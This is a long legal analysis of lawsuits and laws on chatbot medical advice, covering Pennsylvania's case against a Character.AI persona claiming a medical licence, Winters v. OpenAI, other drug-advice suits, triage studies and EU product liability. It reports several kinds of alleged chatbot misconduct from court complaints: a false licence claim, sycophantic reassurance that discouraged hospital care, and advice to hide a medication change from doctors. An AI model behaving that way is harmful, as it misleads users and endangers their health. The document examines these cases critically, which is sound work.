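The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Character Technologies relied on it in an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders, Google and its parent Alphabet in a Florida federal court in October 2024. She alleged that Character.AI had caused the death of her 14-year-old son.

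The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all the plaintiff's claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of them. She agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. Her ruling left that question open while the two sides gathered evidence.

Conway also held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app and not ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems. A court can rule on a missing age check without judging anything that a character wrote. But Pennsylvania's case depends on a character's words, because it is about what Emilie claimed to be.

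The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, criticised Conway's reluctance. The main civil-liberties argument is that people write the training text, engineers shape how a model responds, and users choose what to ask, so the output is still speech even though a program put the words in order. Readers also have a right to receive information, whatever its source. If chatbot output had no protection, a state could perhaps forbid chatbots to criticise its governor or explain where to get an abortion. That danger is serious whether or not the model has any intent to express something.

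Free speech protects people partly because they have thoughts and beliefs that a government might suppress. That reason doesn't apply to Emilie's claim to be licensed, because no one at Character Technologies believed it or wanted to tell the public so. But users still have an interest in reading the output, so this is a weak reason to give it no protection at all.

Pennsylvania could win even if a court treats Emilie's words as speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that criminalized lying about having received a military medal. The main opinion warned against letting the government punish lies in general, but distinguished laws against fraud and impersonating officials. Falsely claiming to have a medical licence is closer to fraud or impersonation, because it can lead someone to accept or pay for treatment. The company's best reply would again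 be that Emilie is a fictional character, and fiction is not a lie. Banning the medical advice itself would raise a harder free-speech problem than banning the false claim to a licence.

*Garcia* will not resolve these questions. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle, and on 15 October the plaintiffs dismissed the case with prejudice, so they can't bring it again. The settlement terms are not on the court's public docket. Moen found that, as of late October, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

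### A lawsuit against a company that is being sold

When Pennsylvania announced its case, the Shapiro Administration said it was seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would apply until the court's final decision. As of early December 2026, no such order was publicly known, nor was any other ruling on whether Emilie broke the law.

On 12 October the company filed for bankruptcy so that it could sell itself under court supervision, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing public health and safety rules, so Pennsylvania's request for an order could probably continue.

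Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, sent the bankruptcy court a list of conditions they wanted any buyer to meet. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that one was the removal of characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys. The states had tried and failed to agree on terms with the company before it filed. They did not formally object to a sale but reserved the right to do so.

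The bankruptcy could give the states more influence than the original lawsuit. A judge has to approve the sale, and a buyer that wants to avoid later lawsuits has a reason to accept conditions. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had bid more than $32 million for the platform, including the brand, the apps and the AI models. The hearing was due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

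The announcement describes the buyer as committed to the site's "high safety and privacy standards", but mentions no condition about characters that pose as doctors. If the sale goes through, an order against Character Technologies alone may achieve little, because another company will be running the characters. Pennsylvania would probably have to add the new owner to the case or sue it separately.

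### Laws written for chatbots

Pennsylvania used a law that predates chatbots by decades. TechTarget's commentator thinks that if Pennsylvania wins, other states may use their own licensing laws in the same way. Several legislatures have chosen to write new rules instead, which avoids some of the argument about who counts as a person and who claimed to be licensed.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Who enforces it |
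|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act | Any person without a medical licence | Practising medicine or claiming to be authorised to | The medical board or a state commissioner, through the courts |
| California's AB 489 | Anyone who develops or deploys an AI system | Words that imply a healthcare licence or a licensed human adviser | Healthcare licensing boards |
| New York's S7263A (a bill) | Chatbot operators | Acting as a licensed professional | The attorney general |
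| Nevada's AB 406 | Companies that offer AI systems | Claiming that AI can provide professional mental health care, or programming it specifically to do so | State authorities |
| Illinois's HB 1806 | Individuals and companies | Offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional | The state's licensing department |

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, is the law closest to Emilie's case. California already restricted who could use professional titles and letters such as "M.D." The new law lets the licensing boards enforce those restrictions against a company that uses those terms in its AI's advertising or "functionality". It also forbids wording that implies that a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation.

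The law covers how the system functions as well as how the company advertises it, so a company can't comply by keeping the word "doctor" out of its marketing while letting the chatbot use it in conversation. The law also names both developers and deployers, which makes it harder for either to blame the other. But it is about terms, letters and phrases, so a portrait of someone in a white coat with a stethoscope seems to fall outside it, even though the picture would suggest a doctor.

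Under California's AB 489, a chatbot that avoids the forbidden wording may still give the same advice. It could discuss the investigator's symptoms, mention depression and explain how antidepressants work, as long as nothing implied that it was licensed or that a licensed person was giving the advice. This leaves people free to use information that is often good. But AB 489 doesn't cover wrong advice from a chatbot that never claimed a title, and Scott Winters's lawsuit over ChatGPT's medical advice has to rely on other law.

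New York's bill could go further. As introduced, it covered several licensed professions, including law, and applied to any substantive answer that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it. Under a rule like that, advice that amounted to practising the profession would still break it even if the chatbot claimed no professional title. Like the order that Nippon Life wants, the bill could deprive people of useful answers.

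Dechert reports that the state Senate passed an amended version on 26 May 2026, which still needed the Assembly's approval. The amendment removed injured people's right to sue. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a full year. That sum is large for a small company but trivial for the biggest developers, and the person who took the advice might receive none of it.

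Under the bill, operators also could not escape liability by telling users that they were talking to "a non-human chatbot system". This would defeat a common kind of disclaimer, but perhaps not Character Technologies' whole defence. Telling users that a character is fictional is different from telling them that it is a machine, since a machine can still give real advice, and a court would have to decide whether that difference matters.

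Other states have concentrated on mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These bans vary in breadth. Nevada's covers both what companies claim and what they build, so a general-purpose chatbot that answers a question about sadness carries less legal risk than one sold as a therapist. Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and lets them use AI mainly for administrative and supporting work. Emilie would have caused legal trouble for its maker in either state.

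Rules about professional titles are easier to enforce than rules about therapy. An investigator can check in a few minutes whether a chatbot claims to have a licence, and a developer can test for the same thing before release. But an official has to read a long conversation about someone's divorce to judge whether it has become therapy, and the company has to make the same judgement while the conversation is going on.

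How much a title adds to people's trust is less certain. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested a human name and a friendly style but not a professional credential, which probably matters more because it suggests expertise. An experiment could randomly assign people to receive the same medical advice from "Emilie" or from "Emilie, doctor of psychiatry", then measure how many in each group followed it. The difference would help legislators estimate how much over-reliance a ban on titles could prevent.

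## Scott Winters's lawsuit over ChatGPT's medical advice

In his lawsuit, Scott Winters says that ChatGPT interpreted his symptoms, named a condition and planned his recovery. He trusted it enough to spend about five weeks mostly in a recliner, and then doctors found blood clots in both his lungs.

Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The facts so far come only from Winters's side. His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, quotes many of ChatGPT's messages, but his lawyers chose which ones.

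### A diagnosis and a recliner

Winters had been ill since 2022 and says several doctors largely dismissed his symptoms. In 2024 he learned he had bacterial overgrowth in his small intestine and chronic inflammation of the prostate. He began using ChatGPT that June, when it ran on the model GPT-4o, and mostly asked about geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked in October why part of his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention and told him to consult a healthcare provider.

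Winters's questions became more personal, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT less often advised him to see a professional. In March 2025 it gave him a daily dosing schedule for two supplements. He uploaded X-rays and laboratory results. OpenAI had also expanded ChatGPT's memory, so it could draw on earlier conversations. Its stored profile of him described him as "faith-centered" and "analytical".

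On 8 June 2025 Winters became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to stop. Emergency staff examined him and said he appeared stable. Once he was home, ChatGPT told him to take it easy. It later attributed his symptoms to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend".

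Two days after the sermon, Winters was too dizzy to stand and crawled to the bathroom. From the floor he sent ChatGPT a photograph showing how far away his recliner was, and it explained how to get back to the chair. According to the complaint, it did not tell him to get medical help. This may be the most damaging exchange in the case, because recognizing that he needed help didn't require a diagnosis. A friend with no medical training would probably have told him to see a doctor that day.

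ChatGPT had also begun to use religious language. It called his stretching exercises "a form of worship" and said he would stand again because he had been "faithful in the recliner". When he told it that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave" and said that most people didn't understand it. When he pointed out that it had first steered him away from medication and was now planning a course of antidepressants, it replied that his nervous system had needed to settle first.

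Winters used ChatGPT for a year, was frightened, and got replies that drew on his own beliefs and medical history. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment used short chats about food, so it can't show how these conditions affect trust.

On 13 July Winters asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT told him it was "not something dangerous". Hours later he had chest pain and could hardly breathe. The hospital found a massive pulmonary embolism, with clots blocking arteries in his lungs. His doctors doubted that he had dysautonomia and attributed the embolism to lack of movement. For several weeks he needed help to walk, eat and dress, and he says he also lost his career and home.

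### What OpenAI says

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said ChatGPT "should never be used as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis or treatment", Quartz reports. He pointed to the company's terms of service and said newer versions are better at recognising when someone needs a doctor.

EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* cites OpenAI data showing that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or roughly 200 million people, ask a health question each week. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which encourages users to upload their medical records. OpenAI says the service supports medical care and doesn't replace it. That distinction makes sense for a patient who wants help reading a test result before an appointment, but less so for someone who asks whether to go to hospital, because a reassuring answer may lead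 them not to see a doctor.

*AI in Health Care*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 and said it had 71 per cent fewer problems with factual accuracy on health questions. In California, a plaintiff generally can't use a later improvement to prove that a company was negligent, but this rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims.

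### The standard of care for a chatbot

To win his negligence claim, Winters has to show that OpenAI owed him a duty of care, breached it and so caused his injury. The duty is probably the easiest to show, since California law starts from a general duty to take ordinary care not to injure others. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker against a user who says ChatGPT's answers harmed him directly.

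The standard OpenAI had to meet is less clear. A doctor who diagnosed dysautonomia by text message, without an examination, would probably be careless. But if courts held every health answer to a doctor's standard, a developer could be liable for mistakes that people forgive in a neighbour or a leaflet. The complaint instead uses the standard of a "reasonably prudent technology company". That may favour OpenAI because, as Goldman pointed out about the Walters case, OpenAI largely sets the industry's practice.

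Winters's lawyers argue that a careful company would have tested GPT-4o for longer and made it stop dangerous medical conversations, as it already does when users request song lyrics or instructions for making poison. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a request for lyrics is much easier to recognise than an embolism hidden among months of questions about dizziness. But ChatGPT only had to recognise that a man on the floor needed an examination, and a developer can test for that with a set of written emergencies.

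Unlike Walters, Winters can cite OpenAI's own admissions as evidence. In 2024 OpenAI published a safety document on GPT-4o that called for more research on "emotional overreliance" and medical uses. In April 2025 it withdrew an update after finding that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The withdrawal shows that OpenAI knew about the danger, but it came before Winters's crisis in June, so the company can say that it acted promptly. OpenAI's later test results would show whether the problem had gone away, and ArentFox Schiff expects plaintiffs to demand such records.

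### Product, service or book

Under strict liability, Winters would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, only that its product was defective and injured him. But the rule applies only to products, and courts usually judge services, such as a medical consultation, by negligence.

ChatGPT has features of both. OpenAI designs one system and supplies it to millions of people, as a manufacturer does. But ChatGPT writes each answer for one person, and the answer does harm only if that person reads and acts on it.

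An older case with a similar name, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), shows the difficulty. Two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court applying California law held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court said charts were different because pilots use them much as they use a compass.

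OpenAI can argue that its answers are text, like the encyclopedia, but its own model writes those answers, while the publisher only printed what its authors had written. Investigating every book would also be a heavy burden for a publisher, whereas OpenAI already tests its models on medical questions.

Judge Conway's distinction in *Garcia* between defects in an app and the ideas it expresses works well for a missing age check but less well for sycophancy, which a jury can see only in sentences such as the one in which ChatGPT called Winters brave.

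If ChatGPT is a product, California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The complaint applies this test badly, because it says consumers would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", which is not what happened to Winters. That passage seems to come from an earlier lawsuit, as do the complaint's references to a statute on damages for people who have died. His lawyers can correct these mistakes, but the test would still be difficult. Consumers who read that ChatGPT makes mistakes presumably expect some wrong answers, though fewer would expect it to praise them for staying away from a hospital.

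The second test asks whether the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. ChatGPT's memory let it talk to Winters in his own religious language, but the same feature could help it account for a user's penicillin allergy. He would have a stronger case if he alleged a narrower defect, such as the lack of a rule that makes ChatGPT urge users who can't stand up to see a doctor.

One judge may decide for many claimants at once whether ChatGPT is a product. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, mostly about delusions and suicide, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says the court found that they share questions of law and fact, and ArentFox Schiff reports that Winters's case has joined them. The order decides only where the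 cases will proceed. In a separate federal case, OpenAI failed to halt a lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and himself, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports.

### Whether a better warning would have worked

The complaint also says that OpenAI failed to warn users properly. It describes as small and meagre the on-screen notice that told ChatGPT users to "Check important info". It is hard to prove that a better warning would have changed what Winters did. In 2024 he had read advice to see a healthcare provider, and people at his church were telling him to go to hospital. A larger notice would probably have made little difference to someone who was already resisting that advice.

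According to the complaint, Winters repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain that he didn't need medical help, so he seems to have been undecided and willing to take its word. He might well have seen a doctor if it had told him that dizziness severe enough to stop him walking needed medical attention that day. But faulting ChatGPT for not saying so is a claim about bad advice, which is hard to separate from the claims about negligence and design.

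### The licence as a shortcut

Winters also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. He wants compensation as well as an order to stop, so he uses the licensing law to support a claim of negligence. If a company broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, a California court presumes that the company was careless unless it proves that it took due care.

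Winters relies on two laws. The first, AB 489, took effect almost six months after his embolism, and ChatGPT never calls itself a doctor in the messages the complaint quotes. The second is California's much older ban on practising medicine without a certificate. That law was in force at the time, but to apply it, the court would have to find that OpenAI practises medicine when its model names a likely condition. If so, OpenAI practises medicine for a great many people every day, including those its model advises correctly.

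Winters would also have to connect the missing licence to his injury. An unlicensed driver who is hit while waiting at a red light has broken the law, but the lack of a licence didn't cause the crash. Winters would therefore have to show that the advice was bad and that it hurt him, which is most of what he has to prove anyway. The presumption could still help him a great deal, because OpenAI would have to produce evidence that it had taken care. Walters lost partly because he couldn't show what OpenAI had done wrong.

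The remaining claims are more unusual. One is that Altman is personally responsible for rushing GPT-4o's release. Another is that ChatGPT violated Winters's constitutional right to privacy by subverting his "mental autonomy". If a court accepted the privacy claim without limits, almost any persuasive advice could violate someone's privacy.

### What the chat logs can prove

Winters has a dated record of every question and answer, whereas patients and doctors in a lawsuit often disagree about what was said. Moffatt's screenshot was similar evidence, but Moffatt only had to show that a statement was wrong and how much money was at stake. Winters has to show what would have happened to his health if ChatGPT had answered differently.

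The complaint explains Winters's injury in two ways. In the first, ChatGPT's advice kept him in the recliner and the lack of movement caused the clots. In the second, he already had clots and ChatGPT delayed their discovery. His hospital doctors thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. Winters says in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks. If he is right, the first clots formed before ChatGPT told him to rest. He can argue that the delay and the rest both made things worse, but the complaint also says he stayed in the chair because he felt faint whenever he moved, so he might have stayed there without any advice.

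For the delay to matter, three things have to be true. With better advice, Winters would have gone to a hospital, the doctors would have found the clots, and treatment would have prevented the crisis. The chance of all three is

P = g × d × t

where g is the chance that he would have gone, d the chance that the doctors would have found the clots if he had, and t the chance that treatment would then have worked. Suppose that d is 80 per cent and t is 90 per cent. If g is 80 per cent, P is about 58 per cent, and Winters has shown that better advice would probably have prevented the injury. If g is 60 per cent, P falls to 43 per cent and he has not. Juries don't multiply probabilities like this, but the example shows how much depends on what he would have done.

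The evidence is mixed on whether Winters would have sought help if ChatGPT had told him to. He kept asking whether he needed it, which suggests that a clear "yes" could have persuaded him. But he had lost confidence in doctors, and emergency staff had told him he was stable. The day after his embolism, he was discussing with ChatGPT how to avoid the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended. OpenAI could argue that he wanted to stay at home and that ChatGPT only agreed with him. His lawyers would answer that agreeing with a dangerous plan is the defect they are complaining about.

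OpenAI can also search the whole record for messages the complaint leaves out. The complaint says that "in many instances" ChatGPT didn't direct Winters to urgent care, which suggests that it sometimes did.

### The user's share of the fault

California courts reduce damages by the claimant's share of the fault, even in strict liability claims. If a jury valued Winters's losses at $2 million and put 70 per cent of the fault on him, he would still receive $600,000, whereas in many other states, a claimant who is mostly to blame receives nothing.

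OpenAI can cite many facts in its defense. Winters has two master's degrees and is married to a registered nurse. ChatGPT told him in 2024 to consult a professional, the screen warned that it could make mistakes, and members of his church urged him to go to hospital. Seeing a doctor would have been a small burden compared with what he stood to lose.

In Winters's favor, he was ill and frightened, and the advice seemed to fit what the emergency staff had told him. He also says that ChatGPT encouraged some of the conduct that OpenAI would call his fault. When he said that he hadn't been able to explain his condition to his wife, it replied that this made "perfect sense" and that even doctors misunderstood such problems. A jury could reasonably blame him for ignoring people who knew him, but it should blame him less if ChatGPT gave him reasons to ignore them.

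### An overdose, a psychiatric crisis and an epilepsy drug

Three other lawsuits involve similar questions. In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, sued OpenAI over his death from an overdose. They say ChatGPT recommended mixing the sedative Xanax with kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). OpenAI replied that the version he used is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) reports that when Nelson's mother questioned ChatGPT's reliability, he told her that it had access to everything on the internet and "had to be right". Lack and colleagues describe this kind of deference, in which people trust a chatbot because they think it knows more than they do.

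David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State, says ChatGPT helped him choose psychiatric drugs and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. A hospital admitted him with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that she had been taking 400 milligrams a day and cut it to zero. She died in February 2026. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026)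 reports that she had exchanged more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT in the previous year.

| Case | Alleged advice | Harm | What makes the cause hard to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson | Mix Xanax and kratom | Fatal overdose | He had also drunk alcohol |
| Rosenthal | Which psychiatric drugs to take, and how much | Admission to hospital | He may have turned to ChatGPT because he was already getting worse |
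| Wan | How to stop an anti-seizure drug | Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy | Such deaths also occur in people who take their drugs |

The alleged advice in each of these cases is more specific than "rest in a recliner", so it should be easier to connect with the harm. Nelson's parents also say that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs and began to coach him only after an update in 2024. If that is true, it is useful evidence about ChatGPT's design, because it shows that OpenAI had already built a safer version.

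Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT advised her to hide the change from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. If this matches the logs, OpenAI will find it very hard to rely on terms that tell users to consult a professional.

### What trials show about chatbots and patients

A randomised trial can show whether chatbots usually make people's medical decisions worse, which lawsuits can't because they start with people who came to harm. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran such a trial with 1,298 people in Britain and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use. Participants read descriptions of medical problems and said what the condition might be and what they would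 do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course in less than 44.2 per cent, no better than people without a chatbot. ArentFox Schiff's summary attributes most of the gap to users who left out symptoms and chatbots that didn't ask about them.

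Winters used GPT-4o, but the trial gives his case only limited support. It doesn't show that people chose the right care less often with chatbots than with web search, so he has to prove his case from his own logs rather than from a general tendency. His situation also differs from the typical failure in the trial, because he described his symptoms for weeks and sent test results. It more closely resembles the models' poor performance at recommending what to do, even when they had all the facts. They were much better at naming a disease than at judging whether someone needed a doctor.

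The participants were imagining their symptoms and had one conversation each. Real patients know more about how they feel and may be more careful or more frightened.

An earlier study by Shekar and colleagues suggests that people can't easily tell good medical answers from bad ones. They showed 300 people answers written by doctors or by an early language model, and physicians had rated the model's answers for accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They found the inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' and were about as willing to follow them. Participants only said what they would do, and current models make far fewer such errors. But the result fits that of Jones and colleagues, whose participants usually followed a wrong assistant when they were unsure.

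A newer test examined the decision that matters most in Winters's case, how urgently a person needs care. In 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, producing 960 answers. According to ArentFox Schiff, it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of emergencies. Its recommendations were much more likely to change when the description included false reassurance. It did not display its crisis message in ten of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts.

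This is worrying for a service that invites people to ask about their health, but the figure covers only emergencies. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies, but it would also send people who only had colds. The test had no human users, so it can't show how many would have called an ambulance anyway. The improvement OpenAI reports for GPT-5.5 Instant doesn't show whether the model misses fewer emergencies, because a factually accurate answer can still fail to send someone to a doctor in time.

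### People with no one else to ask

In the Oxford trial, people without a chatbot could still look up their symptoms elsewhere. Many patients have fewer alternatives. In Chen and colleagues' study of diabetes patients in China, where many areas have few specialists, five of the 21 patients had no formal education. The patients recalled 784 questions they had asked chatbots, including what a standard blood test measured and whether diabetes can be cured. The physicians judged the chatbots' answers good on facts and lifestyle but weak on medication.

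Winters wants the court to order "hard-coded refusals" of questions about diagnosis and treatment, and to make ChatGPT end a conversation when someone needs immediate help. The first order would protect some users but take useful answers away from many others, including people who can't afford a doctor or have to wait months to see one. The second could be dangerous, because if ChatGPT had cut Winters off while he was lying on the floor, he would have been alone without advice. It would have been safer to keep the conversation open and repeatedly tell him to call for help, even if he preferred to talk about getting back to his chair.

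## The European Union's new product liability law and wrong advice

Scott Winters's lawsuit may depend on whether a California court regards ChatGPT as a product. European legislators have largely answered that question for their own courts. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software counts as a product, and manufacturers must pay for certain harms that their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. The directive does not count information as a product, which is a problem for anyone injured by bad advice.

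The EU's new product liability directive requires member states to change their own laws by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that first go on the market or into use after 8 December. The original text had "after 9 December", which left products launched on the 9th under neither the old law nor the new one. A correction in the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) closed that gap.

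A chatbot that is already on the market stays under the 1985 directive, which defines a product as a movable thing or electricity. Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, takes this to exclude computer programs. But a big enough update counts as a new product, for example if it changes what the chatbot does in a way the developer's first risk assessment did not foresee and makes the chatbot more dangerous. Developers replace their models so often that popular chatbots will probably come under the new rules before long, though developers could dispute whether a particular update was big enough.

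### Who can claim, and from whom

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, or the loss of private data. Compensation includes medical bills and lost income, and it covers pain and suffering if national law does. Financial loss alone does not qualify. If Winters lived in the EU and his injury fell under the new rules, his blood clots would count, but Jake Moffatt's air fare, Mark Walters's reputation and Nippon Life's legal bills would not.

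The main defendant is the manufacturer, which includes the developer of an AI system. A company that puts its own name on someone else's product can also be liable as its manufacturer. For example, a pharmacy chain might offer a chatbot under its own brand, using an outside developer's model. If the model makes the chatbot defective, an injured customer can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can argue afterwards about who should pay. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, as many of the biggest AI developers are, its importer or authorised representative in the EU can be liable too.

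The law covers a free chatbot if a company supplies it as part of its business. It does not cover open-source software released non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

### When a chatbot is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The expectations that count are those of the public at large, however trusting or sceptical the individual user was. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, how people can be expected to use it and what its intended users need.

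A chatbot's presentation matters a good deal, because people may reasonably expect safer medical answers from one that its developer promotes for health questions than from one sold for writing poems. Foreseeable use also matters, including misuse that is not unreasonable, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. A developer whose chatbot answers millions of health questions a week can hardly call them unforeseeable. The experiments on warm and confident wording also make it harder to argue that nobody could have expected users to trust the answers too much.

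According to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A disclaimer like the one that helped OpenAI against Walters would therefore offer less protection, although a warning is still part of how a company presents its product and could affect what the public may expect. Terms of use offer no protection, because a company can't exclude or limit this liability by contract.

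The preamble also addresses the unpredictability behind the responsibility gap. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A company can escape liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but not merely because the company itself was unaware of it.

A wrong answer doesn't prove a defect. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) notes that software errors are common and largely unavoidable, and that the law does not demand absolute safety. National courts will have to decide how many errors make a product defective. Lawyers disagree about whether judges may weigh a product's benefits against its risks, as California courts do.

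### Getting evidence from the company

Under the directive, a claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them but, unlike Walters, doesn't need to show carelessness. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it may require the company to compile new documents or present technical material in an easily understood form. The company can ask for evidence in return, which might include the user's full chat history.

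In some situations the court must presume part of the case in the claimant's favour:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose evidence it has to disclose | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | A defect |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The causal link |
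| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two is likely and too hard to prove, or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A fluent but wrong answer is much less obvious, so people who sue over a chatbot will probably rely more on the last row of the table. The preamble names machine learning as a source of technical difficulty, and claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proving their case is too hard.

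### The newspaper and the horseradish

On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a tip for rheumatic pain, written by a member of a religious order and expert in herbal medicine. Readers were to rub oil or lard on the sore area, press on a layer of grated horseradish and leave it for two to five hours. The article should have given the time in minutes. One reader kept the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused severe pain. She sued the publisher and lost twice. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the 1985 product liability directive.

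The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) went against the reader. The judges treated the advice as a service and the newspaper as the medium that carried it. Because the tip was about horseradish, not about how to use a newspaper, the mistake was not a defect in the newspaper itself. The publisher, printer and author were not liable under the directive, although the reader might still have a claim under other law if she could prove that someone was at fault.

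Mantrov supports the ruling. He writes that a newspaper could be a defective product if its ink or paper caused a rash, but not because of its intellectual content, whether or not the publisher had editorial control. In his commentary *Product Liability for Information products*, Machnikowski also accepts the result, but not all of the court's arguments. An American court had reached a similar conclusion about the encyclopedia of mushrooms.

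The new directive keeps this limit. Its preamble states, "Information is not, however, to be considered a product," and gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. This sentence does not appear in the directive's binding articles, so courts have some freedom to decide how broadly to apply it. They will still take it seriously because they use the preamble to interpret those articles.

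### The same tip from a chatbot

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in 2027, after Austria has put the directive into law. A woman in Vienna asks the chatbot how to ease a sore ankle. It writes a recipe for a horseradish poultice in its own words and tells her to leave the poultice on for two to five hours. She keeps it on for three hours and suffers the same injury as the newspaper's reader.

If the court treats the chatbot's answer as mere information, like the newspaper column, and the chatbot as only the medium, her claim would fail before the court considered how often the chatbot makes such mistakes or what the developer's tests had found. She would have to sue under other Austrian law and probably prove that someone was careless.

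If the court instead treats the chatbot as software that worked badly, it has to go through the whole directive:

1. The chatbot is an AI system and therefore software, even though it runs on the developer's servers. It is a product.
2. The developer is its manufacturer.
3. The skin reaction is a personal injury, so the harm counts.
4. She has to show that the chatbot is less safe than the public may expect, or that a presumption applies.
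5. She has to show that this defect caused her injury, again with the help of a presumption if one applies.
6. The developer can try to prove a defence, or argue that she was partly at fault.

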